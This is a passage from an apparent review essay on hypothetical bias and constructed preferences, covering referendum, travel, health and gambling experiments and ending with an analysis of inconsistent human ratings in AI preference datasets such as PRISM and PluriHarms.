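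But developers should not always want to reproduce the choices people make in a hot state. At midnight, the gambler might prefer a response that helps him find a betting site, and regret it the next morning. Someone who kept the money in Pain versus Gain might still believe that keeping it was wrong. A calm rater can judge well how an AI model ought to treat a frightened or tempted person, even if the rater predicts that person's behavior poorly. Developers therefore need to decide whether a rating should measure what people will do or how a model ought to treat them before they count a difference between ratings and behavior as an error.

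## Checks against choices made in ordinary life

The most direct way to test a prediction about people's choices is to observe what they later do. The experiments described so far mostly compared imagined choices with choices whose consequences a researcher had arranged, and researchers can arrange only some consequences, such as the sale of a mug but not of a village water supply. Wlömert and Eggers, quoted by Haghani and colleagues, point out that a study of new products can have real stakes only if at least one of the options exists, so that a participant can receive it afterwards.

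Researchers can use election results, travel records and sales figures as benchmarks to check whether a survey would have given the right forecast. It is harder to find out why a forecast failed, because people may read the newspaper, talk to their neighbours or decide not to vote between a survey in June and an election in September. Haghani and colleagues therefore treat hypothetical bias as one part of external validity, the broader question of whether results hold outside the study. Benchmarks are also scarce, which they suggest is one reason so few researchers have tested choice experiments for hypothetical bias.

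### Surveys and binding votes

Referendums make good benchmarks because a survey can use almost the same question as the ballot, and because everyone has to pay if the measure passes. *Is hypothetical bias universal?* (Johnston, 2006) compares survey answers with a later vote on a proposed public water supply in the village of North Scituate, Rhode Island. A committee used the survey to help it decide whether an official referendum was worth the expense. The survey and the ballot offered the same water supply with the same information. Nobody had announced a referendum when the survey took place, although the questionnaire mentioned that one might follow.

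Poe and Vossler report that at a cost of $250 a quarter per household, support was 48.4% in the survey and 45.7% in the referendum. The difference could easily be due to chance. At $1,000 a year, the price was high enough to give respondents a reason to think about it.

In Corvallis, Oregon, researchers compared surveys with two referendums on property taxes. In *A criterion validity test of the contingent valuation method*, Vossler and Kerkvliet (2003) asked people how they would vote on a riverfront project and used only the answers of those who were confirmed to have voted in the election. The answers matched the election result, and the estimates of willingness to pay from the survey and the election did not differ significantly.

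The other referendum was about money for open space, and how closely the survey matched the vote depended on how the researchers treated undecided respondents. *Externally validating contingent valuation* (2003), by the same two researchers and two colleagues, estimates from the election that households would pay $48.89 on average. The survey estimate was $75.43 when undecided respondents were left out, but $49.67 when they were counted as voting no. Perhaps undecided people tend to leave things as they are. But a forecaster has to choose how to count them before the election, and Vossler and Kerkvliet think that counting them as no votes may have been wrong for the riverfront vote.

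In 2010, voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, decided whether to raise property taxes to pay for things like open space and recreation. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid opposition, so most of the people Vossler and Watson surveyed for *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods* had not heard of it. Only 6% of those surveyed before newspapers covered the proposal knew that a vote was coming. The researchers also asked respondents how much they thought officials would take the survey into account.

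| Group | Voted yes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the referendum | 53.5% | 8,166 |
| All survey respondents | 50.7% | 478 |
| Respondents who expected the survey to have some influence | 57.4% | 370 |
| Respondents who expected it to have none | 25.6% | 91 |

The survey's overall result was close to the actual vote, but it underestimated support by 9 to 11 percentage points in three of the six precincts. Vossler and Watson (2013) report in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality* that these differences disappear among respondents who thought their answers might count. This fits the theory that such people have a reason to answer truthfully.

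Distrust could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects the town to ignore her answer may also expect it to waste her money, and so vote no in both the survey and the actual vote. Respondents who thought the survey would have no influence had an average willingness to pay of about minus $9, though the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If they voted as they had answered, they belong in the comparison. Excluding them makes the overall forecast slightly worse. Because ballots are secret, the researchers could not check how each person voted.

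### A poor match in Zurich

Schläpfer, Roschewitz and Hanley, in *Contingent valuation and real referendum behaviour*, report a much larger error from the Swiss canton of Zurich. In the summer of 1996, interviewers telephoned 816 people in the city of Winterthur and the neighbouring Weinland region and asked whether they would vote for a programme to preserve the Weinland's landscape if it raised their taxes by various amounts. That September, the canton voted on adding 10 million francs a year to its nature and heritage fund, and 57% voted yes. In 2001, the researchers asked the people they had surveyed how they had voted.

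The researchers estimated that the larger fund would have cost those who voted no about 10 francs a year each. In the survey, the same people had said they would pay an average of 330 francs a year for the Weinland programme. Among respondents who named a positive amount, those who later voted no had named almost as much as those who voted yes (520 francs against 556).

The survey was better at predicting votes than amounts. Suppose people vote yes if the amount they stated is higher than their share of the tax. This rule predicts that 87% of the 123 voters with complete answers would vote yes, while 77% said they had. But it correctly predicts only 11 of the 28 no votes.

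People who voted no were also more likely to have declined to name an amount (8 of 42) than people who voted yes (6 of 108). Seven others had said they would pay nothing, and the researchers had classed their answers as protests against the survey rather than as real valuations. Five of the seven voted no. Discarding such answers will therefore make a project look more popular than it is.

The two proposals differed, since the fund also paid to restore historic buildings. Voters received an explanation of about 1,500 words, while survey respondents received only a few sentences. Some people may also have misremembered their vote after almost five years. Schläpfer and colleagues doubt that differences between the proposals could explain such a large error, and suspect that many respondents had not considered their budgets.

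In another Swiss comparison, survey choices matched real ones much more closely. Some municipalities used to hold referendums on immigrants' applications for citizenship, and voters received a description of each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, described hypothetical applicants to people from the same population and compared how much characteristics such as country of origin affected support in the survey and in the real votes. The most accurate survey design they tried showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates were within about two percentage points of the real effects on average.

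### Time on the road

Twelve of the 14 transport studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed found a significant gap between imagined and real choices. In many of them, people understated what they would pay. Brownstone and colleagues (2003) studied drivers in the morning rush hour, using records from a congestion pricing project in the United States. Drivers' real choices implied a much higher value for saved time than their survey answers did. Nielsen (2004) found much the same in a Danish road pricing experiment.

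Drivers may not know how much time a toll lane saves them, which makes road data hard to interpret. Suppose a driver pays $4 for a lane that saves her 10 minutes. An analyst will conclude that she values her time at $24 an hour. But if she believes the lane saves her 20 minutes, she may value her time at only $12 an hour, and a survey that gives this figure would be correct.

Krčál and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in a laboratory. Their participants made choices about unexpected waiting, in real and imaginary versions that differed only in whether the waiting and the money were real. People valued their time 70% as much in the imaginary choices as in the real ones. If they would really pay $20 to avoid an hour's wait, for example, they would say $14. This makes it more likely that the gap on the road arises at least partly because some choices were imaginary, even if mistaken beliefs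 also contribute.

Not all travel surveys are biased in this direction. Li and colleagues (2018) compared a survey with reported trips in Australia and found similar values of time for car travel, but the survey's value was significantly higher for public transport. The two studies without a significant gap were about the routes pedestrians would take in an evacuation, and neither involved money.

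### New products and changing markets

Wlömert and Eggers (2016) tested forecasts of who would take up a new music streaming service. Before the launch, they ran one choice experiment in which answers had no consequences and another in which participants had a real stake. They then looked at what the same people did five months after the service started. The choices with a real stake gave better predictions. Incentives in the laboratory can therefore make answers more accurate about behaviour outside it, as researchers who ran the paired experiments had mostly assumed.

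Araña and León (2013) used a choice experiment on corporate social responsibility to predict market shares, then compared the predictions with real shares over time. The predictions were very accurate at first, but the market later developed in ways that the survey data could not reproduce. They call this dynamic hypothetical bias. Haghani and colleagues explain that a survey records preferences at one moment, while people in a real market try things and change their minds.

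The drift may have little to do with the choices being imaginary, because a shopper who buys a product in its first week may also have stopped buying it a year later. To find out whether imagined choices go out of date faster, researchers would need to make a second forecast from the earliest real purchases and see which forecast stays accurate longer.

### Medical choices

Hypothetical choices match real ones most closely in health. Haghani and colleagues found ten health studies, seven of which reported little or no gap. Most used real decisions as the benchmark, such as which treatment a patient chose, whether someone was vaccinated or which health plan a household bought. Mark and Swait (2004) compared doctors' hypothetical choices of medication for alcoholism with their prescriptions. After a correction for scale, each feature of a drug had the same weight in both. Telser and Zweifel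 (2007) also found strong agreement in older people's choices about hip protectors, which are meant to prevent fractures in a fall.

All ten studies compared real and imaginary choices by the same people. This lets researchers check individual predictions as well as averages, but it may also make the surveys look more accurate than they are. Someone who already takes a medicine has a reason to say she would choose it, if only to be consistent.

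In their review of health choices, Quaife and colleagues (2018) found that surveys are better at predicting who will accept an offer than who will refuse it. Suppose 100 people answer a survey about a vaccine, and 60 of them later get it. The survey correctly predicts the choices of 54 of these 60 (90%), but only 16 of the 40 who refuse (40%). It therefore predicts that 78 people will get the vaccine (the 54, plus 24 who refuse it), when only 60 do.

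An inflated constant, like the one in the salmon experiment, would produce this pattern. A survey in which everybody said yes would identify all the people who accepted and none who refused. Correctly identifying most of the people who accepted is therefore weak evidence unless the survey can also identify those who refused.

### What the successful surveys have in common

In many of the successful surveys, people knew the options, answered a question much like the real one, and could expect to face the decision. But some surveys with these features failed, and others succeeded without them.

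Familiarity helps to explain the results from doctors, who know the drugs they prescribe. Commuters know traffic jams just as well, but their answers understated what they would pay to avoid one. The streaming forecast was about a service that had not started yet, so nobody was familiar with it.

A realistic format may have helped in North Scituate, where the survey closely resembled the ballot. It was not enough in Krčál and colleagues' experiment, where the imaginary choices matched the real ones in everything but their consequences. It was also not always necessary. Swiss voters decided on each citizenship application separately, yet the survey that showed applicants in pairs was the most accurate, perhaps because comparing two people made respondents read more carefully.

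The evidence better fits the idea that imagined choices match real ones when people expect to face the decision. North Scituate was considering a water supply, and a doctor will soon have another patient to treat. The Weinland programme existed only in the survey, and when people said they would pay nothing, the possible reasons interviewers offered them included that the referendum was completely unrealistic. However, few of the people surveyed early in Middleborough knew about the vote, yet the survey's overall result was within three percentage points of the actual one. The open-space survey in Corvallis was about a real referendum, but it overstated willingness to pay by about half when undecided respondents were excluded.

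A survey's accuracy may also depend on what researchers use it to estimate. The Zurich survey predicted the share of yes votes at a low price fairly well, but it predicted how much people would pay very poorly. Similarly, Whitehead and colleagues (2008) found that a survey about beach visits gave reliable estimates of how demand responds to cost, but not of the number of trips. Choice experiments show a similar difference between estimates of trade-offs and estimates of total demand. The travel studies are an exception, because the value of time is itself a trade-off between minutes and money.

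These explanations are hard to separate with so few comparisons, and the groups being compared often differ in other ways. In Zurich's follow-up survey, only 15% of respondents said they had not voted, against 74% in the official records. Of those who had voted, 72% reported voting yes. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Summary of Question 5* (2010) shows that 844 of the 9,010 people who cast a ballot in Middleborough left the question about the tax blank. Habit is another difference, since a commuter may take the toll lane on Thursday simply because she took it on Wednesday.

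A close match between survey and vote totals can also be misleading. If 10% of respondents say yes in the survey and vote no, and another 10% do the reverse, the totals will agree even though one respondent in five voted differently from their survey answer.

### Which of these features rating tasks have

Ordinary rating tasks are realistic in one important way, because a rater reads the responses themselves, while people in surveys usually read a description of a programme or product. She also sees two responses side by side, as in the most successful Swiss design, and doesn't have to put a price on either. She has probably used a chatbot before, although she may never have needed an answer to this particular question.

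A rater usually has no reason to expect that she will face the decision described in a user's prompt. The user often knows relevant things that she left out of the prompt, such as which other medicines she takes, and may see only one response. The user may also change her mind with experience. She might enjoy an AI model's compliments in the first week and find them tiresome by the tenth, while a rater who judges each conversation once would never reach that point. Raters are also not a random sample of users, because they applied for the work.

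The doctors in Mark and Swait's study are perhaps the closest parallel to raters, because they too were choosing for someone else. Their imagined choices matched their prescriptions, which is encouraging for surveys of what doctors will prescribe. But the study did not test whether patients did better on the drugs their doctors preferred. A doctor can also examine the patient and ask at the next appointment whether the drug is working, while a rater has only the prompt and the two responses.

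## Experiments on preferences formed while answering

The studies described so far take a real choice as the standard and measure how far an imagined one departs from it. That makes sense if people already have a preference that the hypothetical question fails to bring out. Many psychologists think people often have no such preference. In their view, people asked what they want form an answer on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent, so a slightly different question would have led to a different answer.

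Forming preferences while answering is a deeper problem than hypothetical bias, because a respondent may form them the same way when the choice is real. If so, making her pay gives researchers a second answer, but not necessarily a truer one.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

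- The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who values the safe bet more should both choose it and ask more for it.

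Students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 students then priced the risky bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Carelessness cannot explain this, because careless mistakes would go in both directions. Across six pairs, students chose the safe bet and priced the risky one higher 42.5% of the time, and did the opposite 3.1% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A 99% chance of $4 needs hardly any adjustment, while a one-in-three chance of $16 needs a lot. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the chances of winning directly.

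In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after long individual instructions. Six always reversed and five sometimes did. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen a safe bet three times in a row, but in the last round priced it at 400 points and the risky one at 550. Someone could sell him the risky bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without having played either bet, and the other person could repeat the trades. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this scheme. Two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

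The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists the objections an economist might raise. The students may have had too little at stake, or asked for a higher price out of habit because the question mentioned selling. They may also have distrusted the experimenters, who, as psychologists, had a reputation for deceiving people.

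Grether and Plott recruited economics and political science students, and paid one group according to a decision drawn at random. Among the 44 students whose choices had no consequences, 56% of choices of the safe bet came with a higher price for the risky one, compared with 70% among the 46 who had money at stake. The opposite reversal, choosing the risky bet but pricing the safe one higher, occurred in only 10% of risky choices in the first group and 13% in the second. Reversals also persisted when the researchers removed any mention of selling.

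Economists later objected that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, which the researchers used to get prices, rewards people for pricing a bet honestly only if they handle combined risks as standard theory assumes. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) avoided the problem by also offering a guaranteed sum as an option. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet, but prices it at $3.80 and the risky one at $7. If she then takes a guaranteed $5 over the risky bet, her $7 price was too high. In their data, overpricing the risky bet explained about two-thirds of the reversals, and contradictory choices explained only about a tenth.

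### An arbitrary number and the orderly prices that follow

Prices for ordinary products can be just as unsteady. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. A student whose number ended in 25 had to accept or reject $25. Each then named the most she would pay, knowing that she might really have to buy one of the products. Four of them show the pattern:

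| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Third fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers would pay more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Yet in every row, students would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

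They suggest that a student has only a range in mind, perhaps $5 to $30 for the average wine. A price of $25 falls within that range, so she could easily say either yes or no. But once she has said yes, she can hardly value the rare wine at less than $25. An economist who saw only her later answers would find them consistent and might conclude that she had known what she wanted before she was asked.

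A suggested price may hint at quality, so Ariely and colleagues used a product that people could fully sample, 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked some of their 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. All participants then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. The average was 40 cents among those asked about 10 cents and 60 cents among those asked about 50 cents, and the difference persisted through nine rounds of real payments.

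In the next experiment the sounds lasted ten times as long, the stakes were ten times as high, and the first figure again came from the social security number. People with numbers below the median wanted $3.55 on average to listen, and people with higher numbers wanted $5.76. But the number had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise among nuisances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

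The same experiment shows how much people rely on comparison. Those who began with the 100-second sound asked for $3.78, and those who began with 600 seconds asked for $5.16, only about a third more for six times as much noise. By the third sound, when everyone had two others to compare it with, people asked for $2.01 for 100 seconds and $7.15 for 600.

Ariely and colleagues mention a related result from Hsee and colleagues (1999). One political candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and another would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, because they could not tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot. People who saw both preferred the second. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad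 even after sampling it.

These findings became a standard argument against treating choices as evidence of people's true interests. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, then repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students who had first considered 50 cents asked for 25.2 cents on average, compared with 19.6 cents for those who had first considered 10 cents. This 29% difference was about half the original one and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.253). The original study had treated every answer above 100 cents as 101, and the difference disappeared when the researchers stopped doing this.

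Maniadis and colleagues warn against reading much into one small experiment. The psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson go further in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) and deny that it was a failed replication. Nearly half of the Bologna answers were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low figure to pull them down. The length of the sound also had a smaller effect than in the original. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 15 cents, which excludes the original estimate of 20 cents. But an increase of 15 cents on top of 19.6 would be 78%, a larger percentage increase than in the original.

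*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, finds that an initial number has a large effect on judgment in general, even after correction for publication bias. But the effect seems to be smaller or absent when the number is plainly random or people have money at stake. Both conditions applied to the business students' prices, which makes that experiment, the most famous demonstration of the effect, one of the less secure.

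### Explaining a choice one did not make

People may also report their own preferences inaccurately. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces. According to a summary in NEJM, 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to decide. Six times, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those cases, he had used a conjuror's trick to hand over the photograph they had not chosen.

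Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, or about 26% counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected, and some praised a feature that their chosen face lacked, such as earrings. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but been too polite to say so.

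Faces are easy to confuse and nothing depended on the answer, but the effect also occurs with taste and smell. In *Choice Blindness*, a 2006 dissertation from Lund University, people who tasted or smelled two consumer goods noticed no more than a third of the swaps. People can also make the opposite error. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), they confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action, and this changed their later preferences.

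These results show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference, which matters wherever researchers ask people to justify their answers as a check on quality. They don't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because someone can prefer one face for good reasons and then lose track of which one she picked.

### Non-attitudes and what comes to mind

Political scientists had found the problem earlier by asking the same people the same questions more than once. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) used interviews with a panel of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

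On a question about leaving housing and electric power to private business, people's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had simply changed their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well, since opinions would have had longer to change. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that most of the others answered as if they were tossing a coin. He called the coin-tossers' answers non-attitudes. If 30% of people never change sides and 70% toss a coin each time, 65% will give the same answer twice.

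Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions might explain the unstable answers. A person with a clear opinion can still give different answers to a vague question if she reads it differently each time. After correcting for this kind of error, Achen found that opinions were far more stable.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers an explanation between these two. Most people have absorbed many arguments on each side of an issue but have never weighed them against each other. When an interviewer calls, they answer from the few that come to mind. Suppose a woman finds ten arguments about a new tax convincing, six for it and four against. If three of them occur to her at random and she goes with the majority, she will say yes two times in three. Her answers in two separate interviews will match only 56% of the time, even though her views haven't changed.

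Because people form preferences while answering, earlier questions affect later answers. In a 1948 survey, just over a third of Americans said they would let Communist reporters work freely in the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should have the same freedom in Russia, the share rose to nearly three-quarters, presumably because the earlier question made people think about fairness.

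Converse's and Zaller's accounts also have different implications for anyone who collects opinions, including companies that ask raters to judge AI outputs. If someone answers at random, like Converse's coin-tosser, asking again produces more noise. Zaller's woman with ten arguments does lean towards the tax, and repeated questions would reveal that, as long as they did not keep reminding her of the same three arguments. An average over thousands of people can be very precise and still depend on how the interviewer worded the question.

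### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The issue can cost the most money in contingent valuation, because courts and governments may act on the figures. The bird study that worried Arrow and colleagues was by William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*. Desvousges's team asked people in shopping malls what their households would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. Different groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

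Researchers call this insensitivity to scope. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the image makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on the price. Defenders of surveys noticed that the questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, and someone who thought about the survival of the species could reasonably treat all three shares as small.

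In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman treat the result as typical and argue that such answers do not express preferences over the good at all. A respondent may be enjoying the thought of helping, expressing anger at polluters, or saying what she thinks would be best for the country. They argue that more careful sampling or a better reminder about the household budget would not help, because the survey would still be measuring something other than those preferences. They would rather use no figure than this one and leave the decision to experts and legislators.

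Hausman was still critical of contingent valuation in 2012, when he published *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*. Carson replied in the same journal issue that insensitivity to scope is the exception. Most studies that test for it find that people offer more for more of a good, and Carson attributes many of the failures to find this to poor questionnaires. Hausman had earlier edited the volume from Exxon's conference, and Carson had worked on Alaska's survey.

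They disagree partly about what counts as passing. A standard scope test requires only that people value the larger good significantly more. Diamond and Hausman propose a stricter test, which requires values to add up. Suppose one group would pay $40 to clean lake A. A second group, told that the government has already cleaned A, would pay $35 to clean B as well. A third group, asked about cleaning both lakes, should offer about $75, apart from a small adjustment for having less money left. If it offers $50, the survey passes the standard test, because $50 is more than $40, but fails the stricter one, because the offer is about $25 too low.

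Ordinary diminishing returns cannot explain the missing $25, because the second group already knew that lake A was clean. So Carson's evidence shows that respondents take some account of quantity, but not that their figures are sensitive enough to support a damages claim. A respondent who says she would pay $40 for one lake and $50 for two has shown that she prefers two lakes to one, but the dollar amounts may be as arbitrary as the price of the keyboard.

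### Constructed or discovered

Paul Slovic brought these findings together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that if choosing and pricing lead to different answers, and there is no better reason to treat one as true than the other, then the method of asking helps to create the preference. Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have stable tastes but need practice to find out what they are. Inexperienced people act on impulse and partly at random. After repeated decisions with real consequences, their choices become more stable and begin to look rational, and eventually they also learn to take other people's rationality into account.

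Some evidence favours Plott. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, studied the bets in repeated auctions, which Collins and James (2015) credit with making reversals less common. John List found in 2003 that fewer than a quarter of visitors to a sports card show would swap the souvenir they had received at random for the other one on offer. Close to half of the experienced dealers swapped, as one would expect of people who know what they like.

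But fewer inconsistencies don't prove that people have discovered a preference they already had, because people can also become consistent about an arbitrary value. To distinguish the two, researchers have to give one group a low starting figure and another a high one, then see whether the groups' answers converge with practice. They should converge if people have a stable underlying taste.

Ariely and colleagues ran such a test with 53 people in eight small auctions for the annoying sounds. The three lowest bidders in each round listened and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others $1. Over nine rounds, the bids within each auction drew closer together, but the two sets of groups did not converge. The average bid for a minute of noise was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the $1 groups.

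Everyone could see the bids on a board, so participants probably learned from one another what a normal price was. Ariely and colleagues note that Cox and Grether's participants had also adjusted their bids towards the market price, which could explain some of the decline in reversals even if participants discovered nothing about their tastes. But nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice, and the highest bidders in each round did not hear the sound again. The experiment is evidence against people discovering their tastes quickly, but they might still discover their taste in wine, for example, over years of buying it.

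The two views may also be right about different kinds of preferences. Someone who buys strawberries every week gets plenty of practice at valuing them, but nobody gets practice or feedback when valuing escort ships in Prince William Sound. Plott's hypothesis gives little reason to expect stable preferences in such cases, because it makes them depend on that feedback.

### Why raising the stakes may not help

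If people construct their answers because they aren't trying, a large enough payment should stop them from doing so. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi tasks that people are known to get wrong. Some had a tempting but wrong answer, and one tested whether an arbitrary number would influence an estimate. Students worked for no bonus, a normal laboratory bonus, or one worth more than a month's income.

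The very large bonus made participants spend about 40% longer on the questions, but their answers improved slightly or not at all, and the errors remained large on every task. These questions had correct answers, unlike a question about what a keyboard is worth, so the study is about reasoning rather than taste. But if people who badly want to be right cannot ignore an irrelevant number when a question has a correct answer, they will probably find it no easier when there isn't one.

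In Holt and Laury's lotteries, by contrast, large real prizes did change people's choices, presumably because people had disliked such risks all along. A stake can make people act on a concern they already have. The students who reversed their preferences also had real money at stake, but it could not help them decide whether to trust their choice or their price.

Hypothetical bias and preference construction can therefore occur separately. Suppose a rater with high blood pressure compares two answers about painkillers. She may know that she wants the accurate one but skim both because she won't be taking the pills. If she had to rely on the answer, she would read more carefully and probably choose better. Now suppose she has to say which of two summaries of a tax debate is more neutral, and has never thought about what neutrality requires. With a month's pay at stake, she might read each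 summary three times and still base her choice on whichever argument came to mind first.

In ordinary life, people who have a stake in a choice often also experience its outcome, which makes the two problems easy to confuse. A shopper who pays for salmon, for example, also eats it. But an employer who pays raters a bonus without ever letting them see how an answer turned out gives them a stake without the experience.

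## Repeated and swapped ratings in AI preference data

If raters form preferences while answering, a rater who sees the same response twice should sometimes judge it differently. Most datasets cannot be used to check this, because developers rarely ask a rater the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two public datasets for cases where raters had scored the same or similar material more than once.

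For the first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to talk with 21 AI models, often about values or controversies. Each participant wrote an opening message, read replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, so these ratings had a small real consequence.

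*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to imagine an AI model giving a helpful answer to each of 150 prompts, and to rate from 0 to 100 how harmful that would be.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

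They also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs. This figure probably comes from a much larger pool described in an appendix, where 24,138 of 43,933 pairs differ by at least 15 points. Given its size, the pool probably includes different models' replies to the same message, which participants were supposed to score differently.

### Identical replies, different scores

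The 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs have a similar problem. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one response better. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

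They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because they saw no plausible basis for a preference, and another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one rater gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's message. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

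The 57% applies only to cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed, not to all ratings. The 25 non-attitude cases are less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. The researchers classified the cases themselves and acknowledge that others might classify borderline ones differently. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries in the non-attitude group. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this strong link between content and category as support for their categories, but it follows largely from their assumption that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

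Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude, so we can learn little from the sample about the value judgments that most concern Ghafouri and colleagues. Models are more likely to give identical replies to a greeting than to a question about abortion, so a search for identical replies will mostly find small talk.

Some of the repeated scores may come from the same occasion, although Ghafouri and colleagues assume they come from different ones. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model at each turn, and a model can produce the same reply twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing the user's money. The rater is unlikely to have received exactly this reply in two conversations. She probably saw two copies side by side and gave one 100 and the other 50. If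 the slider started in the middle, she may not have moved it for the copy that got 50.

### Prompts that were meant to differ

In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of similar prompts. For each of several thousand prompts, Li and colleagues used an AI model to write 11 versions ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Two similar prompts may therefore have been written to differ in how harmful they are.

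Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of the seven pairs of prompts were the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. About 106 of the 240 differences they had counted as inconsistent were in the direction they expected.

Their stricter count is more informative. It includes only equivalent prompts scored more than 30 points apart and cases where a rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. These make up 78 of the 673 comparisons, or 12%.

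The three equivalent pairs provide the best evidence that wording matters, since 17% of the scores on them were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and these two versions may not be fully equivalent. The first mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximising power output, which sounds more like something an engineer might ask. Raters gave the first an average of 80 and the second 65, so many of them seem to have noticed a difference.

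Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using reworded prompts, and two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more. The reported average shift of 17.7 points is hard to reconcile with so few people making changes that large, and the sample is too small to provide much evidence either way.

### Are consistent raters harsher?

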